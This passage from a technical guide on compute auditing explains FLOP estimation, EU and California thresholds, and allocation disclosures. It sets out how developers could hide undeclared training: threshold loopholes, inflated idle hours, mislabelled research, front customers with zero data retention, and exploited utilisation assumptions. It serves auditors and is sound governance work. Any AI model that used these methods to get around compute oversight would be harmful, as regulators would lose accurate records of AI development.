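The threshold is also in dispute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because the current figure would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can amend the threshold and revise its guidelines without a new law, so an auditor should record which versions applied to the project.

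### Ways to stay below a threshold

A developer can also gain capability without adding much to the compute that counts toward a legal threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could allow this. The paper discusses the AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Later rules have closed some of the gaps.

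The executive order did not make clear whether developers had to count fine-tuning toward its compute threshold. A developer with a model just below the threshold could have continued training it, called the extra training fine-tuning, and matched the capabilities of a model above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute, so they proposed counting it above 15%. SB 53 and the EU guidelines now count all of the developer's own fine-tuning.

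The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a third would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold for systemic risk.

Model reuse includes distillation, kickstarting (a teacher model guides the student early in training) and reincarnation (a new model starts from an earlier model's work). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore match a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. The EU guidelines exclude the teacher's training, so the compute counted under them does not reflect this difference.

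In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. This saves an estimated 20 to 76% of training compute, so an expanded model with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to between 7.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. The EU guidelines require providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model, but do not adjust the total for this saving.

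The last technique is to use more compute for inference, for example by letting the model produce many attempts at a problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can usually use about 100 times less for training. The compute that a finished model uses to answer its users doesn't count toward either threshold.

These techniques are a bigger problem for regulators than for compute auditors. The teacher's training, the smaller model's training and the extra inference all use chips, so they appear in the organisation's accounts if they ran during the audit period on chips in the inventory. The teacher's training does not appear if the developer bought the teacher's outputs from another company.

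### Estimating FLOP from the model and its data

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The training compute is then roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are those that the model uses for each token. As an illustration, suppose the invented developer's project was a dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 6 × 10^13 training tokens:

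6 × (5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The factor of 6 comes from three calculations of equal size. The first is the forward pass, which produces a prediction. Most of a transformer's parameters are weights in large tables of numbers. When a token passes through a layer, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight.

Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the prediction error. Every layer receives an error signal from the layer above. The chip combines this signal with the layer's weights to produce the signal for the layer below, and with the layer's inputs to calculate how each weight should change. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight, bringing the total to 6. Updating the weights uses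 very little compute by comparison, because it happens only once per batch of tokens, and a batch may contain millions.

The rule gives wrong answers in several common situations, most of which an auditor can correct for with a little more information.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who counted all the parameters would overestimate this compute tenfold.

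The rule uses the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens. Using the size of the dataset instead would have underestimated its compute by a factor of 164.

**Long passages.** A transformer also compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage, which takes more work as passages get longer. These comparisons increase compute by a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). For a width of 16,384, passages of 8,192 tokens add about 4%, but passages of 131,072 tokens add about 67%. Developers often use very long passages for only a small part of training, which limits the error that leaving out these comparisons causes for the whole run.

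The Commission's guidelines state this last condition in a form that is useless as a check. According to a footnote, the rule works if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even for passages of several hundred million tokens. The footnote should compare a twelfth of the passage length with the model's width instead.

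Some kinds of fine-tuning leave most of the weights fixed, so the chip does not need to calculate how those weights should change. This reduces the compute from 6 to about 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates text and then trains on it. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. The developer may discard many of the answers before training, so the auditor needs to know both how many tokens the model generated and how many it trained on.

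The figure of 2 FLOP can also be used to estimate the compute needed to generate synthetic data, which is the subject of a further loophole in the EU guidelines. Suppose the invented model generates 10^13 tokens to train a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters. Generating the data takes 10^25 FLOP, and training the student takes 3 × 10^24. If the developer keeps the data private, both count, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls to 3 × 10^24, even though the chips did the same work and the student is equally capable.

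### Estimating FLOP from the hardware

The other method starts with the chips:

training FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × MFU

MFU is the right measure of utilisation here, because the EU guidelines and the Forum both leave out recomputed operations. The auditor can also rearrange the formula to find how many chip-hours a job should have taken. In the illustration, each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% MFU the project's training run takes

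1.8 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 4.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds = 125 million chip-hours

The run would take 100 million chip-hours at 50% MFU, or 125 million at 40%. The developer had 80,000 chips available for all 90 days of the audit period, and they could have provided 125 million chip-hours in about 65 days. The claim is therefore plausible, although the run would have used about 72% of the developer's available compute.

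It is easy to use the wrong utilisation figure in the formula. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100% on a run with an MFU of 40%. The Commission's version of the formula specifies only the average percentage of GPU utilisation, so a provider that used the figure from its monitoring software could report more than twice the true amount of compute.

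Using HFU instead of MFU by mistake has a smaller effect. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A run with 40% MFU then has an HFU of about 53%, and using the higher figure would raise the compute estimate from 1.8 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Interruptions cause a similar problem. Large runs stop when chips fail, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. Suppose the chips spent 10% of the 125 million chip-hours waiting. An MFU of 40% over the whole period would then mean about 44% while the job was running. A team that applied the 44% to all 125 million chip-hours would overstate the compute, reporting 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor should therefore ask what period the MFU covers.

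The peak speed has to match the precision of the arithmetic. Some runs use 8-bit numbers for part of the work and 16-bit numbers for the rest, and engineers may calculate MFU against either peak speed. Either works if the formula uses the same peak speed as the MFU calculation, but mixing them changes the result by up to a factor of two.

The Forum describes a cruder version, which multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. For the invented run, this gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.5 times the estimate based on the model's size. The Forum suggests hardware-based methods mainly for initial assessments, and the crude version can show that a small project could not have reached a threshold.

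### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, because a large difference between them may indicate a false declaration. If the hardware estimate is higher, the developer may have overstated the chip-hours or utilisation, or understated the size of the model or the amount of data. A lower hardware estimate would suggest the opposite errors.

Comparing the two estimates is worthless if the developer derived one from the other. Engineers usually calculate MFU by dividing the FLOP given by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Putting that MFU into the hardware formula returns the original figure, even if the reported token count is wrong.

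The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of how fast the job ran. Each chip in the illustration would process about 133 tokens a second at 40% MFU and about 167 at 50%. Logs from the training run record this speed, and the auditor can check it by briefly running the same software on fewer chips, allowing for the difference in scale. If the test shows 167 tokens a second and the developer declared 125 million chip-hours, the run may have needed only 100 million, and the developer would need to explain the other 25 million.

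Plans made before the run can also help check the reported compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can usually tell one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will exceed a threshold. They suggest that the notification to the Commission include the type and number of chips, the expected duration and utilisation, and the model's basic design. Developers often change their plans for good reasons, but a false declaration is harder to reconcile with a plan that a regulator already has.

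Even with good records, two honest teams can report different totals for the same project. Suppose the invented project used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and 10^25 FLOP for private synthetic data, in addition to the final run. Team A follows the common convention and reports only the final run, calculating its compute from the model's size and data. Team B follows the EU guidelines and starts from the 125 million chip-hours. It has not measured its MFU, so it assumes 50%, as the Commission does in its examples.

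| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Left out | 0.2 × 10^26 |
| Private synthetic data | Left out | 0.1 × 10^26 |
| Reported total (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.55 × 10^26 |

Team B's total is 42% higher than Team A's. Of the difference, 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP comes from the teams' different utilisation assumptions and 3 × 10^25 FLOP from their different scopes. If Team B had also counted a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, its total would have been almost twice Team A's.

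The correct total under the EU guidelines is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and both teams' figures happen to be within the 30% margin. That may be accurate enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether the model is above 10^25, but a compute audit needs more precision. An auditor who received only Team B's figure for the final run, and converted it at the true MFU of 40%, would calculate about 156 million chip-hours, 31 million more than the run used. The developer should report the chip-hours for each job alongside the FLOP, so that the auditor does not have to reconstruct them from a total.

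## Recording everything else the organisation ran

The audited project's training run used 125 million of the 201.6 million chip-hours available to the hypothetical developer. The other 76.6 million could have trained a second model with about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% MFU, or they could have gone to answering customers' questions. The auditor needs a list of what else the developer used its chips for to tell which.

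According to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, the company spent about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of that total went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An auditor who checked all of those runs perfectly would still have to account for about 93% of the spending.

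### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed plan for such a list dates from November 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how a company could do this. Both pieces come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

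A company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute, so Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these disclosures, even a plan that doesn't mention compute. Suppose a rule requires companies to wait some months before using a new model for their own research. To enforce it, an auditor needs a record of all the company's internal jobs to confirm that none is running that model. Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible compute is allocated as claimed and checking that there are no hidden uses elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

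The company first logs every job in a database, recording the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours (called chip-hours here). The other fields depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | Who ran it | What it worked on | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
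| External inference, for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, and the transcript unless the customer forbids storage | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference, for the company itself | An internal access key | The same | Whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The owner of the monitor | The same | Which jobs it monitors |

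The links between jobs let an auditor check one entry against another. In Dean and Larsen's mock database, a customer's job and a misuse classifier's job each processed 41 million tokens. If a company reported a large amount of customer traffic and its monitors had processed hardly any of it, the auditor would want to know why. The links also matter because AI agents now start many research jobs themselves. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If use kept doubling monthly, it would grow about eightfold over a 90-day audit period, so an estimate of internal inference from the first week would be far too low by the last.

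Entries for research jobs have no field for the model being trained, so an auditor would have to work it out from the code and datasets. Adding this field would help a compute audit.

Once the log exists, the company converts the compute from its different chips to a common unit. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Finally, the company estimates its idle compute and publishes the totals.

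Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to explain the method, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but less important than verification.

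In the last step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Executives could still lie, and employees could conceal work from them. Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to help with concealment by employees, since a chief executive and board who might be punished for a false report would have reason to investigate their own company.

A log of individual jobs is much more intrusive than a few percentages, so a company might offer the percentages instead. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers agreements between rival states, argues that verifying only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough. The same problem arises in an audit of one company, because a statement that 60% of compute went to training could be true whether the company trained only the model it declared or a secret one as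 well.

### How companies divide their compute

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example disclosure. Its figures are not data about any company.

| Use | Share of compute in the example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Serving customers, with outputs later used for training | 2% |

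The shares add up to 100% only if the last row is separate from the 19%, so customers receive 21% in total. Internal inference has no row of its own, presumably because Dean and Larsen divide it between the two kinds of research.

The split between research and serving customers in this example is realistic for a leading developer. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply a split of about 74% for research and development and 26% for inference. Downing reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third. There is much less evidence for the smaller rows. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending has no separate figure for idle chips, safety research or misuse classifiers.

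The OpenAI figures are approximate. They come from documents that investors received in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The $1 billion listed for research compute is one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion as the true cost in 2024, but assuming three would have added another $1 billion. The figures also probably leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

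Better data came in January 2026, when two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute as they sold shares in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's figure may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owned.

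Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the money. Spending is more useful for a compute audit, because a company that rents chips at a steady price pays in proportion to chip-hours. The greater difficulty is that they had to estimate the cost of the final runs from FLOP, assuming an MFU of 15 to 35% for pre-training and much less for reinforcement learning. On the invented developer's chips, 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would take 0.7 million chip-hours at 40% MFU and 5.6 million at 5%. Logged chip-hours would remove this uncertainty.

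The estimates also show why outsiders cannot do this part of the audit. Denain and Wu counted final runs only for released models, so the rest of each company's research spending includes models it trained but never released. An outsider could not tell from these figures whether a company had trained a secret full-size model or run several thousand small experiments.

Final runs may now be an even smaller part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP each, including reinforcement learning. The most capable ones may have used more. At 40% MFU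 with 16-bit numbers, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At the earlier rental prices of $3.10 and $1.30, Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have paid for between 2.9 and 6.8 billion H100-hours. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have used between 1 and 2.5% of six months' compute.

An auditor should be careful about treating any of these splits as normal. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same chips. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its compute bill for the whole first half, so the earlier split may already be out of date. A company whose allocation looks unusual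 may just have launched a popular product.

### Idle chips

Idle compute includes downtime and hot spares, which are working chips that engineers keep ready to replace broken ones. The invented developer reports 12 million idle chip-hours, equivalent to about 5,600 chips sitting idle for 90 days. That is 6% of its available compute, close to the 7% in Dean and Larsen's example. Under their convention for new racks, however, the developer's idle compute would be 12% of the nominal 216 million chip-hours.

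Idle time is harder to document than work because a training job produces code, log entries and a model, while an idle chip has no entry in a log of jobs. If the auditor counted every chip-hour without an entry as idle, the unexplained remainder would always be zero, and a secret job that the developer kept out of the log would count as idle time. The developer therefore has to support its idle figure with separate records, such as repair tickets, lists of chips held as spares, and reports from the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips). Power readings can help the auditor check whether those chips were inactive.

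Chips that are waiting during a job are a different case. Denain and Wu point out that experiments lose a lot of time to failed jobs, debugging and pauses between runs. A workable rule is to count these hours toward the job while it has the chips reserved, and to call the chips idle only after the job releases them. The same rule would assign servers to inference if they keep a model ready for customers overnight when demand is low.

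Whatever the rule, the developer must count each chip-hour only once. Suppose again that chips spent 10% of the training run's 125 million chip-hours waiting for engineers to restart it after failures. The run's total already includes those 12.5 million chip-hours. If the developer also reported them as downtime, it could hide 12.5 million chip-hours of other work, enough to train a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

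### Uses that are hard to classify

Much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, reduces some kinds of misbehaviour and makes the model a better product. Dean and Larsen classify all such work as capabilities research, even if its main purpose is safety.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of strictness. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid a limit, and that experts can apply without constant disagreement. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they prefer to allow exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count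 harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They would ignore activities that use very little compute.

This seems right for a limit that companies have a strong incentive to evade, but under a cap, a safety project with a small side benefit for capabilities would compete for compute with projects that have no safety benefit. Overlap between safety and capabilities research also affects how well fixed allocations work. Using an economic model of an AI laboratory, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that committing to a constant share for safety research before knowing how productive it will be loses little, unless that research also advances capabilities.

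AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a way to avoid most of the classification. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of published projects, making the safety research less relevant to the systems it really uses. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests allowing some exceptions for sensitive code and starting with about 5% of compute, which is small enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities.

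These labels don't affect the compute balance. If the developer describes 3 million chip-hours of capabilities research as safety research, the hours still count as declared compute and the unexplained remainder stays the same. An auditor can find this kind of false declaration only by looking at the work.

Serving customers can also contribute to training. A company may train a new model on its old model's conversations with customers, or on paraphrases of them. Dean and Larsen count the compute behind those conversations as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total in their example to 66%. A company could also arrange for a customer to generate training data with its model, select the best answers and send them back, and the chip-hours would appear in the log as ordinary sales. To prevent this, the August proposal would have companies agree not to train on customer data and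 not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

Timing makes the rule harder to apply. A company that discloses every two weeks could report a set of conversations as customer service and decide three months later to train on them. The original disclosure, though honest, would then be wrong, so companies would need to correct past disclosures. Chip-hours are simpler because serving the customer and training on the output are separate jobs, and each counts once, in the period when it ran.

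Some customers, such as hospitals or banks, may require "zero data retention", meaning that the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log still records the access key, chip type, time, model and number of tokens for this traffic, and whether any of it feeds into training. It does not include the transcript. Monitors that read the traffic follow the same rule, so their logs do not include the transcript either.

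An auditor can therefore check how much work the chips did for these customers but not what the work was. A developer could hide its own research by running it under the name of a customer with zero data retention. Comparing the log with customers' bills provides a partial check. If the log shows 2 trillion tokens for a customer that paid for 500 billion, the other 1.5 trillion need an explanation. The check fails if the customer is a front company that pays with the developer's money, so the auditor should look hardest at large customers with zero data retention and little visible business.

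### How accurate could a disclosure be?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its allocation voluntarily has only a modest reason to cheat. Once a rule limits its research, every hidden or mislabelled chip-hour becomes valuable to it, and its own engineers build and run the logging system. Apart from outside compute, Dean and Larsen worry most about a company misclassifying capabilities work, which it could drift into by interpreting the rules generously.

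They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. In their summary of this argument, they do not say what the 6% is a percentage of. The disclosure is an estimate of how a company divides its compute, so the figure most naturally refers to error in that estimate. It is a forecast of how a proposed system would perform, not a result from auditing a company.

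The choice of base makes a large difference. If a company reports that it kept capabilities research to the 15% cap and the error is 6% of all compute, the true share could be 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of the reported amount, the true share could be at most about 16%. Basing the error on all compute would allow the invented developer 12.1 million chip-hours of error, enough to train a model with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

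On either reading, an auditor cannot directly use the 6% figure as the acceptable unexplained remainder. A company could account for every chip-hour and still give a misleading split by labelling capabilities research as something else. It could also describe all its declared work correctly and leave out one job. An auditor looking for an undeclared training run mainly needs to know the error in total chip-hours, which could be larger or smaller than 6%.

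### The invented developer's other uses

As an illustration, the invented developer now adds the rest of its activities to the declared training run.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Equivalent chips for 90 days | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's training run | 125 million | 57,900 | Training logs and a speed test |
| Inference | 40 million | 18,500 | Token counts and customers' bills |
| Experiments | 20 million | 9,300 | Job owners, code and datasets |
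| Idle | 12 million | 5,600 | Repair tickets and scheduler reports |

This invented developer is much simpler than a real one. Its single training run takes 62% of its available compute, whereas all of OpenAI's final runs together took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. If it had divided its compute as OpenAI did, its 125-million-chip-hour run would have been part of a total of about 1.8 billion chip-hours. Most of that total would have gone to experiments, for which an auditor would have to rely largely on the log.

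The inference entry is the easiest to test against outside records. Suppose all of it came from the dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters. Each token the model reads or writes takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training, so assume an MFU of 10%:

40 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^14 FLOP per second ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token = 1.44 × 10^13 tokens

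The developer's bills and its records of free use should therefore add up to roughly 14 trillion tokens. If they add up to 7 trillion, either the MFU was nearer 5% or about 20 million chip-hours went to something else. The auditor would need to measure how fast the inference servers run to tell which.

The 20 million chip-hours of experiments have no comparable outside record because nobody bought the results, so the auditor has to rely on the log and the people who ran the jobs. Including the experiments, the developer declares 185 million chip-hours of work and another 12 million of idle time.

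## Reconciling available and declared compute

The hypothetical developer had 201.6 million chip-hours available and reports that 12 million of them were idle. Its chips were therefore active for 189.6 million chip-hours, a figure the auditor can check with electricity meters on the servers. Inference used 40 million and experiments used 20 million, which leaves 129.6 million. If the project's training run used 125 million, as the developer says, then 4.6 million chip-hours, or 2.3% of available compute, are unexplained.

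The weak point is the declared figure of 125 million chip-hours for the run. The developer could have finished the run in 100 million and used the other 25 million for something it did not report. Auditors can more easily confirm that the run needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, because that figure follows from the model's size and the number of training tokens. But available compute is measured in chip-hours, and there is no simple rule for converting between FLOP and chip-hours.

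Baker and colleagues describe three methods for comparing available and declared compute. All three assume that other checks have confirmed the declared work took place.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor compares | Chip-hours | Operations the chips performed | Chip-hours |
| What the auditor must know | Peak speed and the best achievable MFU | Operations per unit of energy, and the ratio of HFU to MFU | The physical signature of each declared job |
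| Error that helps a developer hide work | MFU too low | Ratio too high, or too few operations measured | A signature that other work can imitate |
| Error that makes an honest developer look guilty | MFU too high | Ratio too low, or too many operations measured | A signature too narrow for normal variation |
| Best suited to | Large training runs of a familiar design | Inference | Long, repetitive jobs of either kind |

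### Method A: assume an efficient run

The auditor works out how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken on well-run chips, and credits the developer with that many:

credited chip-hours = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

For the invented run, the result depends heavily on the assumed MFU.

| Assumed MFU | Credited chip-hours | Unexplained chip-hours | FLOP the unexplained hours could produce at that MFU |
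|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 142.9 million | −13.3 million | None |
| 40% | 125 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 111.1 million | 18.5 million | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 100 million | 29.6 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |

The run's MFU cannot have been 35%, because the chips were not active for long enough. If the other entries are correct, it was at least 38.6%.

Suppose the auditor assumes 40%, but the developer's engineers achieved 50%. The run took 100 million chip-hours and the auditor credits 125 million, so the developer has 25 million to use as it likes:

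25 million × 3,600 seconds × (0.5 × 10^15) FLOP per second = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is a quarter of the declared run and more than four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The unexplained remainder is still 4.6 million chip-hours, so auditors cannot detect the hidden work from the balance.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues want the auditor to assume a high MFU, so that a developer cannot gain chip-hours by being more efficient than expected. This disadvantages honest developers. One that ran at 40% would get credit for only 100 million of its 125 million chip-hours, and would appear to have 29.6 million unexplained. The auditor cannot tell the honest developer from the dishonest one by the balance alone, because both have the same inventory, declared model and training data.

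When MFU is near 40%, each percentage point changes the credit by about 3 million chip-hours, two-thirds of the 4.6 million remainder. Errors in the peak speed have a similar effect. In the Nvidia paper *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain that the H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 megahertz in the number formats common in AI, while the rest of the chip can reach 1,980. An auditor who calculated the invented chips' peak speed from the equivalent higher clock speed would set it 8% too high and leave another 9 million chip-hours unexplained. A peak speed that is too low would favour the developer. Baker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might collude with a developer from the same country, so they suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips.

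Inference estimates are even more sensitive to the assumed MFU. The invented developer's 40 million chip-hours of inference assume an MFU of 10%. If the auditor assumed 12%, the same tokens would account for only 33.3 million chip-hours, leaving another 6.7 million unexplained, which is more than the whole original remainder. Inference MFU also varies for legitimate reasons. A developer may choose to answer each customer faster even though each chip then serves fewer customers, so an honest service may run well below the highest achievable MFU.

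To estimate a training run's MFU, Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor look at similar runs on similar chips or model the job theoretically. They say training runs commonly achieve around 50%. More recently, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) reported lower figures in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which tested mixture-of-experts models of several sizes on Nvidia's B300 chips. Leaving out one test of only nine steps, their MFU ranged from 34.1 to 40.1%, measured against the chips' 16-bit peak. For the invented run, an MFU of 34.1% would give a credit of 147 million chip-hours, and 40.1% would give 125 million. The range in one team's results on one type of chip therefore leaves an uncertainty of about 22 million chip-hours.

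Published rates also tend to be higher than those of real training runs. Tao and colleagues reported the highest rate they observed for each configuration, and they sent tokens to the model's experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. When the model learned where to send tokens, as it would in a real run, speed fell by about 1% in one configuration and 9% in another. An auditor who took the published rates as normal would expect a higher speed than an honest developer would usually reach.

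Despite these problems, Method A is attractive because it needs little equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes the same kind of assumption in the audits it proposes for cloud providers. A provider that cannot measure utilisation would estimate a customer's FLOP by multiplying the chip-hours it billed by a default utilisation rate. If the customer achieved 50% utilisation, a default of 35% would understate its computation by 30%, so this error also benefits the most efficient users.

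### Method B: count the operations

Method B avoids the question of how fast the chips should have been. The auditor estimates how many operations they performed, whether useful or not, and compares that number with the declared work:

unexplained operations = measured operations − (declared model FLOP × allowed HFU/MFU ratio)

Idle chips perform no operations, so idle time does not affect this comparison. A developer gains nothing by overstating its idle hours or finishing a declared run early, because any hidden work adds to the measured total. The comparison is still difficult because the chips legitimately perform more operations than the model needs.

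Most of the extra operations come from recomputation, in which chips rerun parts of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually took 1.5 × 10^25. If the auditor allowed no repeated operations, the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP would look like hidden work. If the auditor accepted up to 1.5 times the declared compute, this run would pass, but a developer who had repeated nothing could hide a second job half the size of the declared one.

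A ratio of 1.5 is higher than ordinary recomputation would produce. Repeating the entire forward pass gives a ratio of 8/6, or about 1.33. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 chips with a similar ratio, 1.31. Its reported MFU was 26%, while counters built into the chips indicated 34%, and the engineers traced the gap to recomputation.

Padding adds a little more computation, because chips multiply large matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average overhead of 2 to 5% for large matrices, though some cases reached about 12%. A cap of 1.4 would therefore cover full recomputation and typical padding, and would require a developer with a ratio of 1.5 to explain the excess. It would also let a developer who recomputed nothing hide extra computation equal to up to 40% of its declared FLOP, so the cap should depend on how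 each job ran.

Full recomputation is common in large runs, so an auditor should not treat it as suspicious. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, describes using it for the larger models, which added 25% to their compute. Tao and colleagues compared two versions of a training run that differed only in whether they recomputed every layer. Recomputation reduced peak memory by about a quarter and increased the time per unit of useful work by 26.5%. It also affects Method A, because an auditor who used the faster version as the standard would leave about 21% of the slower version's chip-hours unexplained.

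Inference has no backward pass, so there is normally nothing to recompute. Baker and colleagues note that HFU equals MFU by default. This makes Method B easier to apply, because the auditor can set the ratio between the two at 1 without penalizing an honest developer.

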